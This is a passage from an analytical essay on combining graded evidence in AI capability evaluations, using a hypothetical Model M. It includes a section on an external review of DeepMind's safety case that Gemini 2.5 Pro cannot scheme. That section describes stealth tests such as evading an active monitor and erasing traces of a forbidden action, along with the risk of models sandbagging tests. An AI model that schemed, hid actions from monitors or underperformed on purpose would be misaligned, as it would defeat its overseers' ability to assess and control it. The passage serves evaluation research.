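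Tests can also share a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. If the scaffold cuts off long outputs, a capable model may fail a dozen unrelated tasks for that reason. Tests can share a grader too. A lenient panel can pass bad work on every task it marks, and so can an AI grader that rewards confident prose. Claveau and Grenier point out in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that even separate research teams with different equipment may rely on the same flawed assumption or suffer from the same publication bias.

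Suppose a capable model always passes a certain kind of task, while a model without the ability passes with probability 0.1, and only because the grader is too lenient. One pass is then worth 10 decibans. Two passes would be worth 20, a likelihood ratio of 100, if the grading errors were independent. But if the same grader marked both tasks and is lenient on both or on neither, a model without the ability passes both with probability 0.1, so the two passes together are still worth only 10 decibans.

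Usually the tests share only part of their error. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the grader passes everything, and that otherwise a model without the ability passes each task by luck 5% of the time. The first pass again adds about 10 decibans, but the second adds less than 3. A hundred passes would total only about 13, because more passes from the same grader can't rule out that it passes everything.

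Selective publication has a similar effect. If a capable model fails a test 30% of the time and a model without the ability fails it 90% of the time, one failure is worth nearly 5 decibans against the claim. But if a company runs six such tests and publishes a single failure, an outsider who knows this learns only that the model failed at least one of the six. A capable model would do so with probability 0.88, so the published failure is worth only about half a deciban.

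To find overlaps, evaluators can take each pair of indicators and ask what would most likely make the first one misleading, and whether it would also make the second misleading. This is true of F2 and F3, so the evaluators drop F3, losing at most part of one weak indicator. F1 and F2 could both result from M having seen the answers, but a leak of held-out projects and exposure to a public benchmark would be separate accidents, so the evaluators keep both. A1 and A2 would overlap if the experts who rejected the reports were also the staff in the trial, but the evaluators have no sign of that and keep both. This leaves one strong and one weak indicator for the claim, and two moderate ones against it.

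### Whether varied evidence is better

The principle behind this advice is known in philosophy of science as the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a claim more than repeated evidence of one kind. Landes (2021) lists Keynes, Carnap and Hempel among those who gave it a classic treatment.

Claveau and Grenier describe two ways evidence can be varied. The sources may be prone to different errors, as when two teams with separate graders give M the same project. Or the tests may examine different consequences of the claim, as when one team gives M a project in chemistry and another gives it one in economics.

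The thesis sounds too obvious to need a proof, but Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found that it fails in a simple model. An instrument is perfectly reliable with probability $r$. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability $a$ whether or not the claim is true. Nobody knows which kind of instrument they have. In a version that Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, simplified, two positive reports have the likelihood ratios

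$$\left(\frac{r+a(1-r)}{a(1-r)}\right)^2\ \text{from two independent instruments,}\qquad \frac{r+a^2(1-r)}{a^2(1-r)}\ \text{from one instrument used twice.}$$

Two instruments are better than one used twice only if $(1-a)(1-r)<\tfrac12$, so using one instrument twice is better when $a$ and $r$ are both small. A randomiser that seldom gives positive reports would probably have given at least one negative in two reports. Two positives are therefore a good reason to trust the instrument, and this gain in trust can outweigh the benefit of independence.

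Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like randomisers. If an economist computes the same misleading correlation twice on the same data, the second result will match the first. He therefore replaces the randomiser with a biased source, which always errs in the same direction. A second report from that source then adds nothing, and two independent sources are always better than one source used twice. The table gives the total weight of the positive reports in decibans, for invented values of $r$ and $a$.

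| Source | One report | Two independent sources | Same source twice, random errors | Same source twice, constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful ($r=0.2$, $a=0.1$) | 5.4 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 5.4 |
| Trusted ($r=0.8$, $a=0.5$) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |

AI evaluators encounter both random error and constant bias. If a faulty test environment sometimes records a success at random, running the test again is worthwhile. Leaked solutions cause a constant bias. If M finished two projects because it had seen their solutions, it will probably finish the same two again, and the evaluators will learn nothing from the second run.

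In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Claveau argues that an identical second run would have left physicists indifferent, since they already suspected a hidden bias. Another group, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam from CERN but a different detector. It was therefore open to some of the same errors, but not to a fault in OPERA's detector, which became the official explanation for OPERA's result. Changing only part of the method was enough because the fault was in that part.

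In Claveau's model, making two sources slightly more independent can reduce their joint support for a claim, but only if each source has less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. His way of measuring partial independence is disputed, and the effect disappears under at least one alternative measure.

A more troubling failure appears when the tests examine different consequences of a claim. Consider a test of an AI model, adapted from a numerical example by Claveau and Grenier. The grader has a 75% chance of being sound, an 8% chance of passing everything and a 17% chance of failing everything. A sound grader would pass a capable model on a given hard task a third of the time, and a model without the ability 1% of the time. Starting from even odds, one pass raises the probability that the model is capable to 0.79. If the same grader then passes the model on a different hard task, the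 probability falls to 0.67.

The second success counts against the claim because a capable model would solve both tasks only one time in nine, so a grader that passes everything is now the more likely explanation. If a separate and equally reliable grader had marked the second task, the same formula would give 0.93. Adding new tasks but keeping a doubtful grader may therefore strengthen the evidence less than expected, or even weaken it.

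Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety of evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb. Even in their worst case, more variety helps in about three-quarters of the combinations of values they examined, though that is not the probability that it will help in practice. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, also find that the value of agreeing results depends on how one models unreliability. Evaluators should therefore ask which error worries them most and vary the part of the test that could cause it, rather than rely on counting the kinds of evidence in a dossier.

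### Ordering two indicators without numbers

Evaluators who can't put a number on a likelihood can often say which of two results they would expect more. Sometimes that is enough to rank the results. If $E$ is at least as expected as $E'$ when the claim is true, and at most as expected when it is false, then $E$ supports the claim at least as much:

$$P(E\mid H)\ge P(E'\mid H)\ \text{ and }\ P(E\mid \neg H)\le P(E'\mid \neg H)\ \Rightarrow\ \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\ge\frac{P(E'\mid H)}{P(E'\mid \neg H)}.$$

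This follows from the definition of the likelihood ratio, because replacing $E'$ with $E$ can't make the numerator smaller or the denominator larger. The denominator must not be zero. For evidence against the claim, the replacement can't make the numerator larger or the denominator smaller.

Suppose M finished two of ten projects that the evaluators had kept off every network. If these projects were as hard as the ones in F1, a capable model that was not relying on a leak would be about equally likely to produce either result. A model without the ability would be less likely to succeed on the guarded projects, because no solutions could have leaked. The guarded result is therefore at least as strong evidence of the ability as F1, and the evaluators can agree on this without agreeing on how likely the leak was.

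The rule gives no answer when one result is more expected than the other whether or not the claim is true. F1 and F2 are such a pair, because a high benchmark score is more likely than two finished projects whether or not the model has the ability. So the rule alone can't justify grading F1 as strong and F2 as weak.

To rank the two results, the evaluators need to compare how much more likely the high benchmark score is than the two finished projects, both for a model with the ability and for one without it. Suppose a capable model has a 95% chance of a high score and a 50% chance of finishing two projects, so the score is about twice as likely. For a model without the ability, the chances might be 75% and 2.5%, so the score is 30 times as likely. F1 is stronger because 30 is larger than two. The evaluators don't have to accept any of these four figures, as long as they agree on which factor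 is larger.

The evaluators may not manage even that for A1 and A2. If M lacks the ability, rejected reports are more likely than a trial with no speed-up, because M could still be a useful assistant. But rejected reports are also likely if the claim is true and M succeeds at only one project in ten. The evaluators have no agreed reason to rank either indicator higher, so they grade both as moderate, though the two may not have equal weight.

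### DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

Six outside reviewers graded real evidence in this way when they examined Google DeepMind's safety case about Gemini 2.5 Pro (Barrett et al., 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend.

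DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its deployment and can use them. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. It published the tests, and the reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and weak points.

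The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other.

Two of them then judged, for each claim, whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They gave one of five verbal grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, or disconfirmation. A grade describes how strongly the evidence supports a claim, so a claim with only weak confirmation may still be probable on other grounds.

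The reviewers asked three questions about each set of tests: whether the tests capture the ability in question (proxy validity), whether the model clearly did badly on them (performance), and whether a bad result shows that the model lacks the ability in real use (transfer). The grades were as follows.

| Question | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate | Weak |
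| Performance | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transfer | Weak | Weak |

For both abilities, the evidence gave moderate support to a claim about the tests but only weak support to the claim DeepMind needed, which was about deployment. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but the tests mostly left out the tools, memory and information from earlier sessions that a deployed system may have.

Only two of the five stealth tests did much to support DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to take a forbidden opportunity and then remove the traces. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that an active monitor would miss it. A model with excellent stealth should have done better on both. A third test required long-range rule-breaking, but a model could fail it through poor planning rather than poor stealth.

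Barrett and colleagues are inconsistent about the remaining two stealth tests, which concern patterns of oversight and the sabotage of human decisions. Their appendix on the grades describes both as weak evidence about stealth, because differences in persuasion or time pressure could explain the results equally well. Elsewhere they count the same tests as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. An uninformative test belongs in neither dossier, so anyone tallying the indicators needs to know which they mean.

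The eleven tests of situational awareness overlapped heavily. Nine were variations on one pattern, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The others involved a broken tool and information in log files. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If each distinct test were worth, say, 2 decibans, counting all eleven would give 22 decibans instead of 6, a likelihood ratio of about 160 instead of 4. The model could also have failed for lack of persistence or skill with tools, which would affect all nine variations at once.

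The reviewers had three reasons for not publishing numerical estimates with their findings. The likelihoods would have been highly subjective, and the tests overlapped. The third reason was that the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether their results carried over to deployment, which more exact arithmetic would not resolve. The third reason is the most persuasive, because an evaluator can deal with subjective likelihoods by giving ranges. Verbal grades don't remove the problem of overlap. Someone still has to decide how far to discount nine similar tests, and a grade of "weak" doesn't show how they did it.

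The two people who did the grading said that the process made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend it to other reviewers if time permits. This is one pair's experience with one safety case, and the paper gives little indication of whether another pair would have chosen the same grades. The reviewers had also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards its own case. That is a sensible way to find flaws, but it may have lowered the grades.

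### The reviewers' counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind's evidence does not establish its conclusion. None is evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro can scheme, so they weaken the dossier against that ability without adding to the dossier for it.

The counter-case about the tests has six parts, including the overlap, the doubtful stealth results and DeepMind's failure to rule out sandbagging. Another part is that a model might be aware of its situation but not act on it, which tests of behaviour alone can't detect. Engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and the reviewers know of no way to do that by testing a system from the outside.

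DeepMind also relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and did not argue that these are enough. By comparison, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven families of evidence, including expert judgement, field data and evidence about a system's internal mechanisms. Using several families would help if their likely errors differed.

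Any one of the six parts would defeat the argument from the tests if it were strong enough, but six weak parts would not amount to a strong objection. The reviewers therefore don't have to add up the parts, and overlap between them matters less than it would in a tally.

DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers give two accidents as counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The reviewers add that AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than people can check, and that many copies of a model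 may make the same mistake at once.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's reported loss falls well short of that. The accidents count against DeepMind's main claim as written, which was that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". A defender of DeepMind could reply that its argument was about deliberate scheming, but the claim doesn't mention scheming.

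The remaining objection is that test results cannot justify deployment without evidence about the organisation deploying the model. Developers change models after testing them, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. A model used inside the company might tamper with the software that tests it. Managers might also weaken oversight under commercial pressure. All three are good reasons to doubt that a deployment is safe, but only the first two affect whether a test result shows what the model can do.

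The three questions can also help with Model M, mainly because they separate doubts that a single grade would hide.

| Indicator | Grade | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| F1: two projects finished | Strong | Performance: the solutions may have leaked |
| F2: high benchmark score | Weak | Proxy validity: many models without the ability also score high |
| A1: staff no faster | Moderate | Proxy validity: the trial measured help to staff, not unaided work |
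| A2: reports rejected | Moderate | Transfer: the experts may not have seen the reports on the finished projects |

A1 and A2 have the same grade, but asking the experts would settle only the doubt about A2. Repeating the staff trial, even with more people, would not remove the doubt about A1, because the trial measures the wrong thing.

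## Combining graded indicators by rank and count

The evaluators now have one strong and one weak indicator for the claim about Model M, and two moderate ones against it. The best-known way to compare such lists comes from Benjamin Franklin's 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley, who had asked for advice on a difficult decision. Franklin thought such decisions were hard mainly because people never have all the reasons on both sides in mind at once.

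Franklin divided a sheet of paper into two columns, one for pros and one for cons, and filled them in over several days. He looked for a pro and a con that seemed equally weighty and struck out both. If one pro seemed equal to two cons, he struck out all three. He continued until he could see which side had reasons left. He admitted that nobody can weigh reasons with the precision of algebra, but he believed he judged better with the whole list in front of him.

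Grades allow only the simplest of these cancellations, one item against another of the same grade. Nothing cancels for Model M, because no grade appears on both sides. To go further, the evaluators would have to decide whether F1 outweighs A1 and A2 together, and the grades don't contain that information.

### When only the direction is known

The evaluators would be worse off if they knew only which side each indicator favours. Qualitative probabilistic networks, diagrams that Michael Wellman introduced in 1990, work with this little information. Arrows connect facts that influence each other, and each arrow has a sign instead of a probability. A fact has a positive influence on another if it never makes the other less likely, whatever else is true. Signs multiply along a chain of arrows, so a positive and a negative influence in sequence make a negative one. Where two influences meet, their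 signs add as follows.

| | + | 0 | − | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | + | ? | ? |
| **0** | + | 0 | − | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

F1 and F2 are positive and A1 and A2 are negative, so the result for Model M is a question mark, which means that the direction is undetermined. Signs alone determine the direction only when no indicators have opposite signs, so the result would still be a question mark if fifty indicators supported the claim and one opposed it.

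Signs can reveal that an indicator has no clear direction. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2013) gives a simplified medical example. Antibiotics can cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, but they can also cause diarrhoea by disturbing gut bacteria. One path from antibiotics to diarrhoea is negative and the other is positive, so the signs don't show whether antibiotics make diarrhoea more or less likely.

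Capability tests can have the same structure. Suppose greater ability directly raises a model's score but also makes the model more likely to recognise the test and so hold back. Ability then influences the score positively by one path and negatively by the other. An evaluator who knows only these signs can't tell whether a higher score is evidence of more ability or less.

*Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (2013) explains that an undetermined sign, written as a question mark, usually spreads to most of a network once it enters, even though the original conflict may involve only a few facts. *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) distinguishes two reasons for a question mark. The direction of the influence may depend on the circumstances, or it may be fixed but lost when signs replaced the numbers. If it was lost, adding numbers back where the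 conflict arises can recover it, though in the worst case this takes as much work as a full numerical calculation.

Renooij and van der Gaag instead add a little information by sorting influences into strong and weak. A strong influence changes a probability by at least some cut-off, and a weak one by at most that amount. Experts can sort influences without naming the cut-off. In the medical example, with a cut-off of 0.30, both influences on the path through typhoid are strong and both on the path through gut bacteria are weak. The typhoid path therefore changes the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and the gut bacteria path changes it by at most 0.09, so overall antibiotics don't make diarrhoea more likely.

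A chain of two strong influences guarantees a change of only 0.09, while a single weak influence can be as large as 0.30. An indicator that bears on a claim through several steps can therefore be weaker than any single step. Evaluators should grade an indicator by how strongly it bears on the claim itself, not by how clearly it shows something about the test.

### What the grades settle by themselves

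With strong, moderate and weak grades, evaluators can sometimes reach a verdict that holds whatever numbers lie behind the grades. Assume that the indicators are independent, that all indicators of one grade have the same weight, and that a grade is worth the same on either side. Call the weights $s$ for strong, $m$ for moderate and $w$ for weak, with $s\ge m\ge w\ge 0$. If a dossier has $n_s$ strong, $n_m$ moderate and $n_w$ weak indicators, its total weight is

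$$s\,n_s+m\,n_m+w\,n_w \;=\; w\,(n_s+n_m+n_w)+(m-w)(n_s+n_m)+(s-m)\,n_s.$$

The right-hand side builds up each indicator's weight in steps. Every indicator contributes $w$, those graded moderate or higher contribute a further $m-w$, and strong ones contribute another $s-m$. The total therefore depends on three cumulative counts: the number of strong indicators, the number graded moderate or higher, and the number of indicators altogether.

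None of the three steps can be negative, so if one dossier is at least equal to the other on all three counts, its total can't be smaller, whatever the weights are. If it is lower on even one count, some choice of weights gives it the smaller total. If it has fewer strong indicators, those weights are $s=1$ and $m=w=0$. If it has fewer indicators of moderate grade or higher, they are $s=m=1$ and $w=0$, and if it has fewer indicators altogether, they are $s=m=w=1$. So one dossier dominates the other exactly when it is at least equal on all three cumulative counts. If it is also higher on one of them, and the weights are positive and differ between grades, its total is strictly larger.

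Evaluators can check for dominance without algebra by extending Franklin's method. They try to pair each indicator in dossier A with its own indicator of the same or a higher grade in dossier B. Dossier B dominates if they can pair every indicator in A.

The counts for Model M are these:

| Dossier | Strong | Moderate or higher | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (F1, F2) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Against (A1, A2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

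The dossier for the claim leads on the first count and the dossier against it leads on the second, so neither dominates. With $s=3$, $m=2$ and $w=0.5$, the totals are 3.5 for and 4 against. Lowering $m$ to 1.5 reduces the total against to 3, which reverses the result even though both sets of weights respect the order of the grades.

Subtracting one total from the other shows what the evaluators disagree about:

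$$(s+w)-2m=(s-m)-(m-w).$$

The evidence favours the claim if the step from moderate to strong is larger than the step from weak to moderate, and counts against it if the step is smaller. The evaluators only have to agree on which step is larger, not on all three weights. That question is still hard, but it is much narrower than whether Model M can do research.

The counts also show which further checks could settle the comparison.

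| Change to the evidence | Counts for | Counts against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 falls to moderate because a leak looks likelier | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 2 | The dossier against dominates |
| A2 drops out because the experts never saw the reports on the finished projects | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | The dossier for dominates |
| A new moderate indicator supports the claim | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 2 | The dossier for dominates |
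| Three new weak indicators support the claim | 1, 1, 5 | 0, 2, 2 | Neither dominates |

Investigating the leak or asking the experts what they read could produce dominance in an afternoon, but running more easy benchmarks never would, because weak indicators don't change the middle count.

These results depend on the assumptions, including that indicators with the same grade have equal weight. A1 and A2, for instance, may differ in weight although they share a grade. If weights can vary within a grade, one indicator is sure to outweigh another only if its grade is higher. The only dominance in the table that still holds is the one that follows from dropping A2, because a strong indicator is then compared with a single moderate one. In the other two cases, the verdict depends on two moderate indicators having equal weight.

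Dominance also does not account for a claim's prior probability, so the claim may remain improbable even when the dossier for it dominates. The derivation assumes only two hypotheses. With three, counting can fail even when every grade is right, as the next section explains.

### Rules that assume a size for the steps

Dominance often fails to settle a comparison, so evaluators who want an answer have to assume something about the size of the steps between grades. Parsons, in *Qualitative Probability and Order of Magnitude Reasoning*, describes a trade-off in methods of this kind between safe conclusions that are correct but unhelpful and bolder ones that are more useful but can be wrong. Dominance is the safe option, and three common rules are bolder.

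The simple tally counts the indicators on each side and ignores their grades, which amounts to assuming that the steps are zero. For Model M, the result is a tie, two against two. Before the evaluators removed F3, it was three to two for the claim. Splitting one benchmark into two can change the verdict, so the tally is easy to manipulate, or to distort by accident. Equal weights sometimes predict well in other fields, as a later section discusses, but there someone has usually chosen the items beforehand and made sure they don't duplicate each other.

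Under the strongest-item rule, the side with the highest-graded indicator wins, and the sides tie if both have an indicator at that grade. *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon, 2014) defines this rule for choices between options, such as holidays, that each have pros and cons. To apply it to a capability claim, one treats the indicators for the claim as pros and those against it as cons, then compares the whole list with an empty one. F1 is the only strong indicator about Model M, so the rule favours the claim, and would do so even if twenty moderate indicators opposed it.

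Levelwise tallying gives priority to higher grades and counts the indicators within each grade. The evaluators first compare the number of strong indicators for the claim with the number against it, and the side with more prevails. If the numbers are equal, they compare the moderate indicators, and if those are also tied, the weak ones. Model M has one strong indicator for the claim and none against, so the method favors the claim at the first step and the evaluators never reach A1 and A2.

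Levelwise tallying gives the same result as adding up weights that rise steeply enough from one grade to the next. Dubois and colleagues show that it is enough to multiply the weight by the total number of indicators at each step up in grade. With four indicators, a weak one could be worth 1, a moderate one 4 and a strong one 16. The totals for Model M are then 17 for and 8 against.

Steps of that size are plausible in a small dossier but not in a large one. Suppose a strong indicator opposes 19 independent moderate ones, each worth only 3 decibans, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Levelwise tallying gives the right verdict only if the strong indicator is worth more than 57 decibans, a likelihood ratio of about 500,000. No evaluation of an AI model comes close to that, because the chance of a leak, a marking error or a faulty test environment is far higher than one in 500,000. So the more moderate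 indicators evaluators collect, the less they should trust a rule that ignores them.

Where the boundaries between grades lie can also change the verdict. Suppose one indicator for a claim is worth 6.2 decibans and two against it are worth 5.8 each. If all three have the same grade, the dossier against the claim wins by two to one, which is correct because it totals 11.6 decibans against 6.2. But if the boundary between moderate and strong is at 6, levelwise tallying favours the claim, because the only strong indicator supports it. Evaluators should therefore fix the meaning of each grade before they know what the verdict will be.

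### When the strongest indicators cancel

The strongest-item rule and levelwise tallying agree about Model M, but they can disagree when both sides have a strong indicator. Suppose the evaluators ran the 30 new projects proposed earlier and M finished none of them, which they grade as strong evidence against the claim. Suppose also that A2 is no longer included, and that M scored high on two more benchmarks that don't overlap with F2 or with each other. The dossier for the claim now has one strong and three weak indicators, and the dossier against it has one strong and one moderate.

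Franklin would strike out the two strong indicators, one on each side, and then ask whether the three weak ones equal the moderate one. The strongest-item rule compares only the strongest indicator on each side, so the result is a tie. Under levelwise tallying, the strong indicators also tie, but the next grade has one moderate indicator against the claim and none for it. This decides the result against the claim, and the weak indicators are not considered. A simple tally favours the claim by four to two. Neither dossier dominates, since the cumulative counts from strong to weak are 1, 1, 4 for the claim and 1, 2, 2 against it.

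| Rule | Assumption about weights | Model M as it stands | M with the strong indicators cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Any weights that respect the grades | No verdict | No verdict |
| Simple tally | All indicators are equal | Tie | For |
| Strongest item | The top grade outweighs everything below it, and extra indicators of the same grade add nothing | For | Tie |
| Levelwise tallying | One indicator outweighs all those of lower grades together | For | Against |

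After the cancellation, the right verdict depends on whether a moderate indicator is worth more than three weak ones. If a moderate indicator is worth 4 decibans and a weak one is worth 1, the evidence goes against the claim by 4 to 3. If a weak indicator is worth 2 instead, the evidence favours the claim by 6 to 4, but levelwise tallying gives the same answer in both cases.

A tie can also hide a serious conflict. Dubois and colleagues distinguish indifference, in which a person would be happy to toss a coin, from incomparability, in which any choice leaves them with a reason for regret. Their more cautious version of levelwise tallying returns no verdict if the pros favor one option and the cons favor the other at the highest grade where the options differ. In the case above, it would stop at the two strong indicators and return no verdict. This seems the better response for a capability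 claim, because when two strong indicators contradict each other, something is usually wrong with a test. Before counting benchmarks, the evaluators should find out how M could finish two of the old projects and none of the new ones.

### The axioms behind the rules

Dubois and colleagues also wrote down axioms that a reasonable rule might satisfy and proved which rules satisfy them. Some of these axioms are hard to dispute. For example, replacing an item with a better one should never make an option worse, and a pro and a con of the same strength should block each other. Two further axioms distinguish the strongest-item rule.

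Negligibility requires that an item that outweighs each of two others also outweighs them together. Closeness preservation requires that an item that ties with each of two others also ties with them together. Both are simplified here, since the general axioms cover comparisons between whole sets of pros and cons. The theorem is that a rule that always gives either a preference or a tie satisfies the full list of axioms if and only if it is the strongest-item rule.

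Independent evidence violates both conditions. If F1 is worth 10 decibans and A1 and A2 are worth 6 each, F1 outweighs either of them but not both together. The evaluators disagree about this kind of case, so an axiom that rules it out can't help them. Closeness preservation is even less suitable, because it implies that two equally strong independent successes are no better evidence than one.

Closeness preservation makes sense for tests that share an error, such as the nine near-identical situational-awareness tests in Google DeepMind's safety case. Evaluators can deal with the overlap by counting such a group once, at the grade of its strongest member. They can then combine the groups by a rule that takes their number into account.

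The strongest-item rule has another weakness, which Dubois and colleagues call the drowning effect. Suppose two hotels are equally overpriced and one has a swimming pool. The high price is the most important item for both, so the rule ranks them equally despite the pool. This violates preferential independence, the condition that items common to both options shouldn't affect the choice between them.

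Levelwise tallying satisfies that condition, because the two high prices cancel and the pool then decides. Dubois and colleagues prove that it is the only rule with all of the following properties:

- It keeps every clear preference that the strongest-item rule gives.
- It always returns either a preference or a tie.
- It is transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
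- It satisfies preferential independence.
- It leaves the ranking of single items unchanged.

The result also supports Franklin's method. Under any transitive rule with preferential independence, people can add or remove a set of items that cancel out without changing the verdict.

The theorem is a good argument for choosing levelwise tallying over the strongest-item rule, but not for using either rule to compare evidence. Its first condition assumes that one strong item outweighs any number of moderate ones. An evaluator who doubts that F1 outweighs A1 and A2 together will reject that condition, and then has no reason to accept the theorem's conclusion. They could also reject the requirement that every comparison produce a verdict, since an evaluator can legitimately find that the grades in a dossier don't settle the question.

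### Taking the highest level that any test suggests

Some capability testing follows a one-sided version of the strongest-item rule, in which successes count and failures don't. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put this into a formal model. They place the danger of an AI system on a single scale $y$ and assume that each test can detect a certain level. Their estimate of the system's danger is the highest level that any test suggests:

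$$\hat y=\sup\{\,y : M(y)=1\,\},$$

where $M(y)=1$ means that the tests detected danger level $y$. Ten failed tests don't lower the estimate if one severe test succeeds.

The model assumes that a system always fails tests for levels above its true one. A success then proves that the system is at least that dangerous, and the estimate is a lower bound. That suits early warning, which Bova and colleagues set out to model. The main risk is that the tests miss something. If the true level is $y_t$ and a capability threshold lies below it at $y^*$, the probability that the tests fail to show that the system has crossed the threshold is

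$$\exp\!\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right),$$

where $r(u)$ is the sensitivity of the tests at level $u$. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.5 per unit of danger and the system is two units above the threshold. The tests then miss the crossing with probability $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. Doubling the sensitivity reduces this to about 0.14.

For Model M, this approach would take F1 as proof of the ability and give A1 and A2 no weight. But the formal model assumes there are no false successes, and F1 may be one. If false successes can occur, taking the highest result becomes less reliable as the number of tests grows. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is 64%. A developer that runs hundreds of tests and acts on the highest result will raise many false alarms unless it checks each surprising success by hand.

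### How people balance pros and cons

Levelwise tallying has some experimental support as a description of how people choose. In *Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons*, Bonnefon, Dubois and colleagues (2008) asked 62 adults to make 33 choices about trading stamps from an invented country. The stamps were either rare and coveted or common, and nobody knew their monetary value. Receiving a rare stamp was a strong pro and giving one away was a strong con, while common stamps served as weak pros and cons. Participants could choose either option, say they were indifferent and would accept a random choice, or say they couldn't decide and wouldn't accept one.

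The researchers compared the answers with the predictions of eight rules, including the three above. Levelwise tallying did best, predicting 77% of the answers on average, and was the closest match for all 62 participants. Five of the choices resemble a capability verdict because each sets a single list of pros and cons against doing nothing.

| Trade on offer | Levelwise prediction | Accepted | Refused | Indifferent | Couldn't decide |
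|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain one rare stamp, lose four common ones | Accept | 79% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Gain four common stamps, lose one rare one | Refuse | 0% | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| Swap one rare stamp for another | Indifferent | 3% | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Swap rare stamps and gain a common one | Accept | 73% | 10% | 3% | 14% |
| Swap rare stamps and lose a common one | Refuse | 3% | 83% | 0% | 14% |

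In the first two rows, most participants did the opposite of what the simple tally predicts. The strongest-item rule predicts indifference whenever a rare stamp is at stake on both sides, as in the last two rows, but most participants there let the rare stamps cancel out and chose based on the common one.

The even swap in the middle row is an exception. Over a third of participants refused it and hardly anyone accepted. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that people may value a stamp more once they own it, or that strong negative items may weigh more heavily than strong positive ones in general. If evaluators have a similar bias, a strong indicator against a claim won't cancel a strong one for it, even though both have the same grade. Evaluators would then be using two scales, and neither the dominance condition nor levelwise tallying would describe how they weigh evidence.

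People also found it hard to cancel when several strong items were involved. In one choice, participants could gain one rare stamp and lose two, or gain four common stamps and lose one rare one. After cancelling, both options lose one rare stamp, so levelwise tallying favours the option with the common stamps. Although 45% of participants chose it, another 45% said they couldn't decide.

The experiment measured what people choose, and people can't be wrong about which stamps they prefer in the way an evaluator can be wrong about whether Model M meets the stated claim. It also used only two grades of stamp and never offered more than four common stamps against a rare one, so it doesn't show whether participants would have given up a rare stamp for twenty common ones.

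The result mainly gives evaluators a reason to be careful about relying on agreement. If several colleagues read the two dossiers and all favour the claim because of F1, they may share the habit of looking at the strongest item first. Asking each of them whether F1 would still outweigh three moderate indicators, or six, would show whether they have considered how much more F1 should count than a moderate indicator.

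## Choosing among three or more capability levels

So far the evaluators have asked only whether the claim about Model M is true. But M's success rate could also fall between the claim's one in ten and the rival's one in a hundred, so there are three possible levels: High, Middle and Low. Counting indicators can fail with three levels in a way that it can't with two.

### A majority cycle

Suppose the evaluators have three indicators and cannot estimate likelihoods for any of them. They can only rank the capability levels by how well each would explain the result.

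| Indicator | Best explanation | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project test: M finished two of ten projects | High | Middle | Low |
| Expert review: M's reports were partly sound, but none was acceptable | Middle | Low | High |
| Design test: M scored almost nothing when planning experiments | Low | High | Middle |

The evaluators chose the odd-looking ranking for the design test because they suspect that a High model might fail on purpose, while a Middle model would have tried and scored something.

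The evaluators now compare the levels in pairs. High beats Middle on the project test and the design test. Middle beats Low on the project test and the expert review. Low beats High on the expert review and the design test. Whichever level the evaluators choose, two of the three indicators support another level more strongly.

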